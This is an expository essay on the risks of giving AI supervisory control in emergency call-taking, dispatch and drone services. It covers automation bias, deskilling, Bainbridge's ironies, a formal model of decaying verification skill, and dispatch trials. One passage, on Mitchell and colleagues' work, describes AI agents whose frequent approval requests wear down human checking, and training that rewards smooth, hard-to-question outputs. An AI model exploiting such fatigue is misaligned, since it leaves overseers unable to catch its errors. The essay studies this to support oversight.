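# Risks of Handing Supervisory Control to AI in Safety-Critical Public Services

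## What supervisory control is and how it passes to AI

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it work and steps in when needed, instead of doing the task by hand. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight. Emergency call centres and police and fire drone units are moving towards it. Software can now transcribe a call as the caller speaks, suggest how urgent it is, choose which vehicle to send and fly a camera drone to the scene, while a member of staff supervises.

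Much of the case for the arrangement depends on that trained member of staff noticing the software's errors and correcting them. This holds only if the person can notice errors, and still can after several years in which the software did most of the work.

*From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of emergency medical services, uses "AI" for systems that learn patterns from data, such as speech recognition or a language model that sorts calls. It uses "automation" for devices that execute a fixed procedure, such as a powered stretcher. The distinction is less clear in practice, since clinicians described products that combine the two. Research on supervision mostly uses "automation" for both, and much of it comes from aviation and nuclear power. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) think that those older fields addressed similar questions, but that the scale and opacity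 of current AI systems create new difficulties for whoever supervises them.

### Undersea arms and the ten levels

Much of the vocabulary of supervisory control comes from undersea research. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Divers were reaching depths at which the work became too risky and too costly. Murky water and time delays hampered direct remote control, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do one-off jobs unaided. Sheridan and Verplank, then at MIT, favoured a compromise in which a device with its own sensors and computer would act alone for short periods under restricted conditions. A person would monitor it remotely and occasionally reprogram it or take the controls.

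For example, an operator at their laboratory taught an experimental arm to unscrew a nut by leading it through the job, recording each position with a button, and adding a rule to keep turning if the nut still resisted a pull. The operator could then run the whole job with one button, and could grab the control stick or press stop at any moment. Taking over was still awkward, because the operator's lever and the arm were now in different positions and had to be realigned before manual work could resume.

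Sheridan's short later statement, *Automation*, divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. A service that leaves its staff the monitoring and gives the other five functions to software or a vendor has kept little of the job.

Sheridan and Verplank described a scale of ten levels of automation. At level one, a person does everything. At levels two to four, the computer offers options and then suggests one. At level five, it carries out its choice if the person approves. At level six, the person has some time to stop it before it acts, and at level seven, it acts and then reports what it did. At level ten, it decides everything, including whether to tell anyone.

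A single ladder describes automation only crudely, because a system can be highly automated at one stage of a task and barely automated at another. In 2000, Sheridan and two colleagues therefore split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) criticise such ladders for covering only who decides and who acts, when most known failures occur earlier, as the person tries to make sense of the situation.

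### Control, oversight and the loop

Manheim and Homewood also distinguish control from oversight, terms that laws and policies tend to use interchangeably. They define control, following research on company boards, as the capacity to start, constrain or stop an action. Oversight is watching what others do, with or without stepping in. A dispatcher who can cancel an ambulance has control over it, while a manager who reads last month's response times has oversight but may be unable to affect any particular call. Oversight prevents harm only when somebody can act on what they see. To act in real time, that person must understand what the system is doing and have enough time to intervene before the damage occurs. A car's fuel injection, for example, runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers build the limits in beforehand.

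In most regulation, "human oversight" covers people monitoring, questioning, overriding or stopping an automated system. Gaube and colleagues add that oversight must be deliberate and carried out by named people trained for it, and that its success is measured by whether harms become rarer and less severe. They are wary of arrangements that make overseers responsible without giving them the power to prevent harm. A more demanding concept, meaningful human control, requires that the system respond to relevant human reasons and that its outcomes be traceable to people who can answer for them.

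The most common shorthand describes where a person stands in relation to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined the positions for robotic weapons, and *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article on the US Department of Defense, still uses much the same set. In a public service, a person in the loop approves each action before it happens, a person on the loop watches and can veto, and a person out of the loop learns of the action afterwards, if at all.

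These labels describe the person's position but not how well the person does the job. Human Rights Watch recognised this when it counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was very limited. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, find that the phrase "human in the loop" combines several traditions. In aviation the human is there to prevent harm, in weapons policy to authorise the consequential act, and in machine learning to give responses that help train the system. An operator who clicks "approve" 200 times a day may be doing all three jobs at once.

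### The ways supervision fails

Automation bias is following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Automation complacency is checking a system less because it has usually been right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of experiments, found both in experts and novices. Complacency appeared when several tasks competed for a person's attention, as they do on a busy call-centre shift, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either.

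Situation awareness is a person's perception and understanding of what is going on around the task. People who only watch tend to lose it, which contributes to the out-of-the-loop problem, the difficulty of taking over well after a period of passive watching. Lost skill also contributes. Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because automation has removed the practice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, uses the term only for skills a person once had. It points out that each act of delegation may be reasonable and that the harm comes from many such acts adding up.

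A reviewer may pass a bad decision for different reasons, which can look identical from the outside. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes the expert who has not followed events, the reviewer who defers to the aid, and the reviewer whose competence has deteriorated. The third lacks verification capacity, the ability to detect a specified error without the automated checker. A good briefing may be enough for an expert who has lost track of events, but it does not help a reviewer who can no longer recognise the error.

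### One call, from answer to review

Suppose a woman rings the emergency number. Her neighbour has fallen off a ladder behind a row of houses and is talking strangely.

The call-taker first has to find out where the emergency is. Software that only recommends shows a live transcript and a probable address, and the call-taker enters the address that seems right. If the software acts unless vetoed, it enters the address in the record, and the call-taker has to notice, while listening to a frightened caller, that "Mill Lane" should be "Hill Lane". If it acts alone, a synthetic voice takes the call and no employee hears the caller. Researchers have already built Auto311, an automated system for non-emergency calls, which *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026) cites as related work.

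The next task is call triage, which means sorting emergency calls by urgency and by the kind of help to send. *DispatchMAS* (2025) explains that triage is hard because callers are distressed and information is scarce and ambiguous, so national standards lead call-takers through structured questions about symptoms. The neighbour's confusion might come from a blow to the head, from a stroke that caused the fall, or from drink. If the software only makes a recommendation, the call-taker sees a suggested priority and picks one. Under a veto arrangement, the suggested priority takes effect after, say, ten seconds unless the call-taker rejects it, so a call-taker who spends those seconds calming the caller accepts the priority without considering it. When software sets the priority alone, the only human judgment involved is that of whoever chose its thresholds, perhaps a year earlier.

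The choice of vehicle affects other callers too. A dispatcher who receives a recommendation can notice, before sending the nearest ambulance, that it is also the last free one on that side of town. If the software sends it unless someone objects, the dispatcher must notice this while the crew is already on its way to the garage, and changing the decision then delays the response by minutes. If the software sends it without giving the dispatcher a chance to object, the dispatcher learns from the map that it has been sent.

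At this point, some services would also launch a drone under a drone-as-first-responder programme, often to reach the scene before any officer or crew. If the system only recommends a launch, a pilot checks the weather and the route and then launches the drone. With a veto, the drone takes off at the end of a countdown unless the pilot stops it. The pilot can still turn it back later, but by then it may have filmed people's gardens. With no human step, it takes off as soon as the triage code appears. The video goes to the dispatcher, who may change the choice of vehicle because of it, so an early error can affect a later decision. If nobody has corrected the "Mill Lane" error from the first minute, the drone goes to the wrong garden, and the dispatcher could see an empty lawn and downgrade the call.

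A week later, somebody reviews how the staff handled the call. When this is done manually, a senior colleague listens to a sample of recordings and marks them against the protocol. Software can recommend which recordings to review. It can also score every call and let the score stand unless the reviewer objects, or score the call, write the feedback and assign retraining without human involvement. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* cites an existing system, LogiDebrief (2025), that uses language models to automate debriefing.

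In this last step, the software checks the people. Gaube and colleagues would class this work as systemic oversight, in which someone looks across many cases in order to change the system or the organisation before the next failure. A service could expect quality review to reveal, for example, that its triage software has started to under-rate head injuries. Once software does the reviewing, finding that problem depends on one program catching another's mistakes. If the scoring also rewards agreement with the triage code, a call-taker who rightly overrode the code loses marks. Manheim and Homewood observe that an automated factory line with a human inspector can be described either as two systems, one checking the other, or as a single system that includes a human. If software replaces the inspector, there is no person in the system under either description.

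### Three claims that need different evidence

Concerns about handing supervisory control to AI are often raised together. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, that prolonged use of AI erodes the skills oversight requires, and that people end up outside the decision loop. All three claims may be true, but they describe separate problems. A person can supervise badly from the first day without getting any worse, and an institution can eliminate a dispatcher's job even when the dispatcher is competent.

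Experimenters can directly test the claim that humans supervise badly today. They plant known errors in the software's output, count how many the supervisors catch, and compare the supervisors with people who do the same work without the software. Accident investigations provide further evidence by showing how supervision failed in a particular case, but they cannot show how often it fails because they start from cases that went wrong.

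*The human's ability declines over time.* Showing this requires testing the same people, or closely comparable ones, on the same task before the software arrives and again after months or years of use, with the software switched off for the later test. Gan and Gan explain that a person may perform better with a tool today while learning less from the work, and a single measurement with the tool present cannot show whether this is happening. *AI as Teammate* treats deskilling as the easiest failure to spot, because the drop shows up in assessments the person used to pass, but this holds only where somebody still assesses people unaided. Even a clear drop could have other causes, such as less effort or a different mix of cases. Gan and Gan therefore propose a study that would link records of the work each person still does to repeated tests of what that person can detect.

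*The institution gradually removes the human's role.* Tests of individuals cannot establish whether this is happening. The evidence is in several years of an organisation's records: the share of calls a person hears, who has authority to override, how long the veto window lasts, and how many hours of unaided practice the training budget pays for. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes what one might expect to find, with agents handling routine cases, people handling unusual cases and breakdowns, and the apprenticeship pipeline under threat. Gan and Gan give an economic reason why a well-run organisation might knowingly do this. In their model, the better the automated checker, the less an extra unit of human skill contributes while the checker is working, so practice looks like a poor use of money.

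Headcounts are weak evidence either way. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where submissions rose by about 60 percent between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make the decisions, grew by only 32 percent. A call centre could likewise keep the same number of staff and still run short of people who know when to overrule the triage code.

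## Theories and models of how human supervision weakens

### Bainbridge's ironies

Recent papers on supervising AI still start from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page article about process plants and cockpits. Bainbridge asked what work remains for operators after a designer has automated as much as possible. The designer may regard operators as unreliable and want them out of the system, but the operators keep whatever tasks nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary mix, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them.

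The operator usually has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails, which requires manual skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and then overcorrects. The skill of precise timing fades without use, so someone who once ran the plant well by hand but has only watched it since may now perform like a beginner. They also have trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Because takeovers happen when something has already gone wrong, the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

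Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge, which also fades without use. People recall knowledge easily if they use it often, and they acquire this kind only by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom teaching alone does little. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, skills that later generations could not be expected to have. The same could be true of a call centre. Dispatchers who handled calls unaided for ten years may supervise triage software well, but their performance is weak evidence of how recruits who arrive after the software will do.

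Even a well-practised operator needs an up-to-date understanding of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop it. An operator who has to take over at once must act without that understanding.

Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but it is then unclear who will notice when an alarm has stopped working. Making operators keep a log does little to keep them attentive, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

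Bainbridge thought it a more serious problem that managers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called checking such a computer an impossible task. A dispatcher is in much the same position when software recommends an ambulance after comparing every vehicle and route in the county.

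The last irony in "Ironies of Automation" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. This advice is hard for managers to follow because a system's good record can be used to justify cutting the training budget.

Bainbridge argued from plant experience and other people's experiments, and reported no new data. About thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply the idea to the usual remedies of training, procedures and design, any of which can worsen the problem it is meant to solve. Bainbridge had already noticed one such case, in which organisations train operators to follow instructions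 and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions do not cover a situation.

### Attention and deference

Attention can lapse on the first shift, before skills have had time to fade. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey give attention the central role in both complacency and automation bias. A call-taker who is typing an address while calming a frightened caller has little attention to spare for checking a triage code that is nearly always right.

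How often either occurs depends on the person, the situation and the automation. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer may not prevent it. Both problems can affect supervisors whose skills have not declined.

Deference is a separate mechanism, in which a person looks at the case and accepts the software's answer anyway. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment that distinguishes deference from lack of ability. When AI advice appeared automatically, the rate at which participants withheld judgement fell from 35 percent to 1 percent. Across the conditions that offered no reward for accuracy, people with AI answered more questions but were right less often (9.2 percent against 27.5 percent), yet their average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a hundred-point scale. Rewarding accuracy made people more cautious and more accurate,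 with or without AI. The experimenters concluded that AI had changed people's willingness to judge but not their capacity to do so.

That conclusion applies to people who already have the ability to judge for themselves. *The Capability Transfer* argues that when people begin their careers with the tool in place, their unwillingness to judge eventually keeps them from developing that ability. So deference can lead to deskilling, although the two call for different remedies.

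Suppose triage software gives a head injury too low a priority code and the call-taker accepts it. To find the cause, a supervisor could play the call-taker a recording of a similar call, with the software off and no other tasks. If the call-taker still misses the injury, they probably lack the skill to recognize it. If they catch it, the supervisor could play another similar call with a wrong code on the screen, again with no other tasks. Accepting that code would suggest that the call-taker defers to the software, while rejecting it would suggest that divided attention caused the original error.

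Mitchell and colleagues combine all three failures in the thesis that "oversight degrades the overseer." They write about AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by themselves and ask a person for permission along the way. The requests come so often that people stop reading them closely, and the material behind each one is too long to check, so people take shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passed its tests. As people do less of the searching and doubting themselves, they lose practice at it.

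Their argument also includes a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signs of human approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even harder to question. A vendor that retrained triage software on the codes call-takers had accepted would run this risk, because it would treat any wrong code they accepted through inattention as correct.

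This position paper claims more than its evidence supports. Some of the studies it cites tested people using AI for their own work, such as writing essays, rather than supervising a system. A supervisor who investigates doubtful cases and learns how they turned out might well gain skill. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the plan is still unfolding. This makes adaptation harder, but finding out whether people manage it requires repeated measurement.

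### Skill as a stock that runs down

The theories so far explain how supervision could weaken but not by how much, or why a careful organisation would allow it. Gan and Gan take up both questions with a formal model. They leave attention and deference out of it and treat verification capacity as a stock, which wears away and needs topping up:

$$K_{t+1} = qK_t + u_t$$

Here $K_t$ is current capacity, $q$ is the share that survives to the next period, and $u_t$ is the practice and training that become effective by then. Capacity in the next period is the surviving capacity, $qK_t$, plus $u_t$. Practice and training can replace the lost routine work if people learn as much from them.

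Capacity matters because it helps to detect errors. Gan and Gan combine three sources of evidence: what people could notice without specialist training, what their expertise adds, and what the automated checker adds. In the units of their numerical illustration, the share of errors detected is

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{0.25 + K + G} - 1.645\right)$$

where 0.25 is the untrained baseline, $K$ is human capacity and $G$ is the strength of the checker, which drops to zero in an outage. The function $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The constant 1.645 reflects a rule that people may wrongly flag 5 percent of sound cases. Without such a limit, a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

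Each further piece of evidence usually helps less than the one before. Suppose training raises a staff's capacity by one unit, from 2.46 to 3.46. Under the formula, detection rises from 50 to 61 percent with no checker, from 72.0 to 78.7 percent with a weak checker ($G = 2.25$), and from 99.6 to 99.7 percent with a strong one ($G = 16$). A manager who buys the strong checker therefore sees hardly any benefit from training until the checker fails.

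Gan and Gan express this as a sign condition:

$$\frac{\partial^2 m_w}{\partial K\,\partial G_w} > 0$$

$m_w$ is the probability of missing an error while the checker works, and $G_w$ is the checker's precision in that state. More skill always reduces misses, but the condition means that it reduces them by less when the checker is more precise. An organisation that minimises its costs will therefore cut back on training.

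The condition always holds if reviewers are allowed to wrongly flag more than 2.28 percent of sound cases. Under a stricter limit it can fail, because skill and the checker can reinforce each other while detection is still poor. With a 1 percent limit, for example, this happens when the combined evidence detects between about 4 and 28 percent of errors. Even under a strict limit, a better checker still reduces investment in skill if the existing checker and the untrained baseline together already catch at least half of the errors.

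The result also depends on people adding information while the checker works. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models workers whose skill is a reserve for when the AI fails. It distinguishes the AI's capability, which is how good its output is when it works, from its reliability, which is how often it works. Of the two, only reliability affects how often the reserve is needed. A call-taker who hears the caller and sees a suggested code is closer to Gan and Gan's case. The reserve model fits better where a synthetic voice takes the call and staff step in only when it fails. In a service of that kind, how rare failures have become should be a greater concern than how good the software is.

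The human's evidence must also be independent of the checker's. If the call-taker and the software rely on the same wrong map, adding their evidence together overstates what they can detect.

### What happens when the checker fails

To show the effect over time, Gan and Gan simulate three organisations that differ only in their checkers. Each foresees that skill will fade, bears the full cost of every missed error, and chooses the practice and training that minimise its total expected cost. In each period, 15 percent of capacity disappears. The checker is out of service 20 percent of the time in the long run, but a working period has only a 3 percent chance of being followed by an outage, so both working spells and outages tend to last. The table shows what happens when an outage follows a long working spell.

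| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors detected, checker working | Errors detected as the outage begins | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These numbers come from a simulation, not workplace measurements, and Gan and Gan chose its parameters for illustration. A call centre could not use the table to predict what its own staff would catch. The simulation shows that an organisation can improve its checker, manage its staff sensibly and still end up much weaker in an outage. Measurements of endoscopists and airline pilots show weaker unaided performance under automation, but they do not show that this mechanism caused it.

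Readers can check the last row by hand. After a long good spell, the organisation with the strongest checker has a human capacity of only 0.48. Adding the baseline of 0.25 and the checker's 16 gives 16.73. Its square root is 4.09, and subtracting 1.645 leaves 2.45, which corresponds to a catch rate of 99.3 percent. An outage removes the checker's 16, leaving 0.73, and the same steps give 21.5 percent. People with no specialist training would catch 12.6 percent.

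The gap between the organisations is widest at the start, because rebuilding begins immediately, and it narrows to 6 points after ten periods. The model does not specify how long a period is, and a longer period would make this result less reassuring. If a period were a week, an emergency service would be short of competent reviewers for much of two months.

As its need for skill falls, the strongest-checker organisation gives up practice first and keeps a little training, because the first units of training cost less than keeping people on routine work. If an auditor asked whether it still trained its staff, it would truthfully answer yes.

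Average uptime also gives little warning. Gan and Gan compare two patterns of failure, both of which leave the intermediate checker unavailable 20 percent of the time. If each period's outcome is independent of the last, a first unit of skill is worth 2.46 in the model's cost units, whether or not the checker is currently working. If outages persist, that unit is worth 4.38 during an outage but only 1.98 while the checker works. A service with long working periods and occasional long failures therefore has less reason to invest in skill while the checker works, which is the only time it could prepare.

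### Why retraining comes too late

In a separate example, Gan and Gan work out what a service needs if it plans to retrain its staff after a software failure. Suppose the service needs a capacity of 1 to meet its detection target, loses 10 percent of its capacity each period, and starts training on the day of the outage. The training first adds to capacity four periods later.

If the service starts with exactly 1, it meets the target on the first day and then falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. To have 1 left at the last of these four points, it must start with

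$$\frac{1}{0.9^3} \approx 1.372$$

The exponent is three, although the delay is four periods, because the first of the four decisions falls on the day the outage begins, and skill fades only in the three intervals between decisions. In general, a service with a training delay of $L$ periods needs a starting stock of at least $q^{-(L-1)}$ times its requirement. The reserve grows quickly with the delay. At the same rate of loss, a delay of eight periods would call for a starting stock of about 2.09 times the requirement.

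The calculation assumes that no new staff are already in training, that working by hand during the outage does not restore skill, and that the outage lasts until the new training takes effect. A service with a class about to graduate could hold less. Manual work would probably restore some skill, but callers would get worse service early on while staff relearned the work.

### When accepting the decline is reasonable

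In this model, each organisation knows that its staff will lose skill but decides that keeping the skill costs too much. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) studies a similar trade-off, in which a decision-maker chooses how heavily a worker uses AI, and that use raises productivity now but erodes skill. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, even a decision-maker who looks ahead can rationally choose long-run skill loss. Warning such a decision-maker about complacency would change nothing, because they have already taken the loss into account.

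The choice can also benefit the public. Over a long run of good and bad periods, Gan and Gan's organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0 percent. The organisation with the strongest checker does worse during outages, missing 41.3 percent against 23.0, but outages take up the smaller share of the time. If a missed error does the same harm whenever it happens, requiring the weaker checker to keep people in practice would hurt more people than it saved.

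That conclusion depends on assumptions that may not hold for an emergency service. Gan and Gan assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. But a storm that brings down the network could also bring many unusual calls, and a reserve based on equal error rates would then be too small. They also assume that the organisation bears all the harm, whereas much of the harm from a missed stroke falls on the patient. When the organisation with the intermediate checker bears only 30 percent of the harm, it keeps a capacity of 0.57 instead of 2.46 and detects 23 percent of errors at the start of an outage instead of 50 percent. Liability can correct that incentive, but nobody has set a minimum standard for skill, and even a fully accountable organisation may keep too little to meet one.

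An organisation that can postpone its decisions, suspend the service or switch to an independent second checker may need few skilled people in reserve, or none. An emergency line can hardly suspend its service, and neighbouring lines are of limited help if they depend on the same vendor. It could instead tolerate more false alarms. In the model, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent increases the most exposed organisation's detection rate at the start of an outage from 21.5 to 50.6 percent with no extra skill. For an emergency call centre, though, that would mean sending ambulances to more people who do not need them, possibly on its busiest day.

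Another option is to set a floor, such as detecting at least half of all errors even in an outage. In the illustration, this adds about 15 percent to the costs of the organisation with the strongest checker and nothing to the costs of the other two. With a floor, the service also doesn't need to estimate how likely a rare outage is, which it can seldom do from its own records. Whether a floor is worth the money is partly a question for the public. Gaube and colleagues likewise call for a discussion of which human capabilities are worth the time and resources to maintain.

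Competition for workers may push some employers to maintain their workers' skills. In Singh and colleagues' model, workers prefer jobs that build valuable skills, so an employer who cannot compete on pay can attract them with such jobs. Public services with fixed salary bands are in a similar position. However, the incentive is strongest for workers whose skill is already close to the AI's. An employer who doesn't have to worry about workers leaving gives the most practice to the least skilled, who have the most to learn. The risk of losing workers can shift practice to the most skilled. A call centre, for example, might keep its veterans in practice while its newest recruits mostly watch.

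### If the machine is much better

A more radical view, which has real evidence behind it, is that a sufficiently good machine makes the human's skill unnecessary. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which humans and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them did bring gains where the AI was not the stronger partner.

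*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the benefit of AI advice as the information it adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using it badly, such as by counting the same evidence twice. A call-taker who suspects that a confused man is drunk may feel surer when the software agrees, although both are relying on the same slurred words. If the penalty is large enough, the AI does better alone, and a human with a veto makes the service worse. Bainbridge's impossible task supports this conclusion, since a person who cannot follow the machine's reasoning has little basis for overruling it.

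On routine calls that argument may well be right, and a service gains little by keeping a person there only for appearances. The main reply is that good average performance can hide cases where a person is still needed. Waymo's driverless cars, which Singh and colleagues use as an example, have crash rates below human benchmarks, yet they still rely on guidance from remote specialists when the road is ambiguous. People are also needed during outages, when the automated system is unavailable.

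*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on people who rate AI outputs for training, argues that human input will still be needed to confirm that systems act in accordance with human values, however good AI raters become. In an emergency service, somebody has to decide how many unnecessary ambulances are acceptable to prevent one missed stroke. That is a reason for people to set the software's goals, but it does not require anyone to watch individual calls.

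The reply from unfamiliar cases assumes that people will do better than the machine on calls unlike any it has handled. Bainbridge's argument gives reason to doubt this if they no longer handle ordinary calls. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes the result as a fragile arrangement in which people stay accountable for outcomes but lack the hands-on experience to deal with critical failures. Singh and colleagues find that the incentive to keep workers engaged can be greatest at intermediate reliability, because people learn most from a system that usually works but sometimes fails, and have few chances to learn from one that is nearly perfect.

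Human checkers can also miss errors in unfamiliar cases, even without a visible outage. If a new street drug produced symptoms that were new to the triage software, the software would keep issuing codes as before. Gan and Gan's reserve calculation begins only when somebody recognises the failure. Until then the screen looks normal, and even highly skilled call-takers will pass on the errors if they are too busy to check the codes or too used to accepting them.

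## Controlled experiments with dispatchers, monitors and drone operators

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the software, so a difference in results is hard to attribute to anything else. Few researchers have run such trials in working emergency call centres. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found eighteen studies published between January 2021 and August 2026, of which only two were randomised trials, one in Copenhagen and one in central Sweden. Most other experiments on supervision took place in laboratories, where volunteers, many of them students, watched simulated gauges or flew simulated drones.

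### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

When a person's heart stops outside hospital, a dispatcher who recognises it can get the caller to start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. In Copenhagen, a machine-learning model analysed emergency calls and estimated the likelihood of cardiac arrest second by second. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the model's warnings helped dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests in calls from September 2018 to December 2019. Software from the same vendor also went into live use in Seattle.

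When the estimate passed a threshold, the system determined at random whether to show the dispatcher an alert. In about half of these calls, a conspicuous warning appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the rest, the system only logged the time of the alert. The dispatchers, all nurses or paramedics, could ignore an alert or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle carrying a physician. The researchers later checked the calls against the Danish cardiac arrest registry and analysed those that were real arrests. They excluded some cases, such as those in which somebody had started resuscitation before calling.

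Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1 percent) with alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5 percent) without them. If the alerts had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 15 percent of the time (P = .15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups.

Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial around a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5 percent of the arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. The counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so the alerts may have helped a little. They might help more where dispatchers miss more arrests. *Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle* cites recognition rates from 46 to 98 percent in different studies.

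Dispatchers did so well in the trial partly because it included only arrests that the model had caught. Across all the calls the model processed, its sensitivity was 85.0 percent and the dispatchers' was 77.5 percent. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that the dispatchers and the model missed the same patients, with the model missing fewer. A later analysis of the model's errors, which Lee and colleagues summarise, links its misses to misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing and language barriers, all of which can also mislead a human listener. A dispatcher supervising this model would probably have caught few of the arrests it missed.

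The model's servers were too small for the load, so it processed only 169,049 of the 226,130 incoming calls, or about three-quarters. Dispatchers handled the rest without its help.

### Why ignoring an alert can be sensible

The model's higher sensitivity makes it sound like the better judge, but cardiac arrest is rare. Of the 169,049 calls it processed, 1,110 were arrests, or about one in 150. The model caught 85.0 percent of them, which is about 944. Its specificity was 97.4 percent, so it wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of the other 167,939 calls, which is about 4,366. The share of alerts that were real, the positive predictive value, was therefore

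$$\frac{944}{944 + 4366} \approx 0.178$$

or about 18 percent. The dispatchers' specificity was 99.6 percent. That is only 2.2 points higher, but on this many calls it is the difference between roughly 4,400 false alarms and 700. When dispatchers thought they were dealing with an arrest, they were right 55.8 percent of the time.

The model would have needed a specificity of about 99.4 percent for half of its alerts to be real at the same sensitivity. Speech and language models are much better than they were in 2019, and a current one might reach that level. Dispatchers would then have a much stronger reason to act on its alerts, but nobody has rerun the trial to see whether they would.

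The 18 percent figure overstates how useful the alerts were, because many of them concerned calls that the dispatcher was already treating as very serious. Dispatchers gave almost two-thirds of the calls with false alerts the full cardiac-arrest response anyway. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest. So when an alert pointed to a more serious problem than the dispatcher had recognised, it was right roughly one time in thirty. A dispatcher who has just heard a caller describe a patient sitting up and talking has good reason to discount such an alert.

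The service as a whole might still want dispatchers to heed the alerts. Those 1,519 responses would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7 percent, and some services would accept that increase for 54 more recognised arrests. Dispatchers also faced a crude choice between ignoring the alert and sending everything. Asking the caller again, straight away, whether the patient was breathing normally might have taken fewer resources.

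The Copenhagen dispatchers tended to disregard the alerts, which may not have been a mistake. Over-reliance would have meant sending physicians to healthy people because of an alert. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call the neglect of automation "disuse" and attribute it mostly to false alarms, which often arise because whoever set the alarm's threshold did not consider how rare the condition was.

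Hildt points out that no study has investigated why the dispatchers acted on so few of the alerts. Poor training, lack of trust and alerts that came without an explanation are all plausible reasons, and Blomberg and colleagues regretted not having taught the dispatchers more about the model. But the false alerts would be enough to explain why dispatchers ignored so many. If so, training people to obey the same alerts would mostly lead them to send more ambulances unnecessarily.

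### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

The Swedish trial had a more favourable result. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied situations in which several low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. After the dispatcher selected the patients on screen, a tool scored each patient's risk and, in a random selection of cases, showed the dispatcher which patient it ranked highest. The dispatcher discussed the case with the nurses who had taken the calls, but could send the ambulance to any of the patients.

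The researchers judged the decisions by the first vital signs that the ambulance crew measured on reaching each patient, or the first ones from the emergency department where those were missing. With the tool, the ambulance went to the sickest patient, or one equally sick, in 68.3 percent of 660 situations, compared with 62.5 percent of 585 without it. Picking at random would have scored 55.7 percent, so neither group did very well at a task that is hard to do by telephone.

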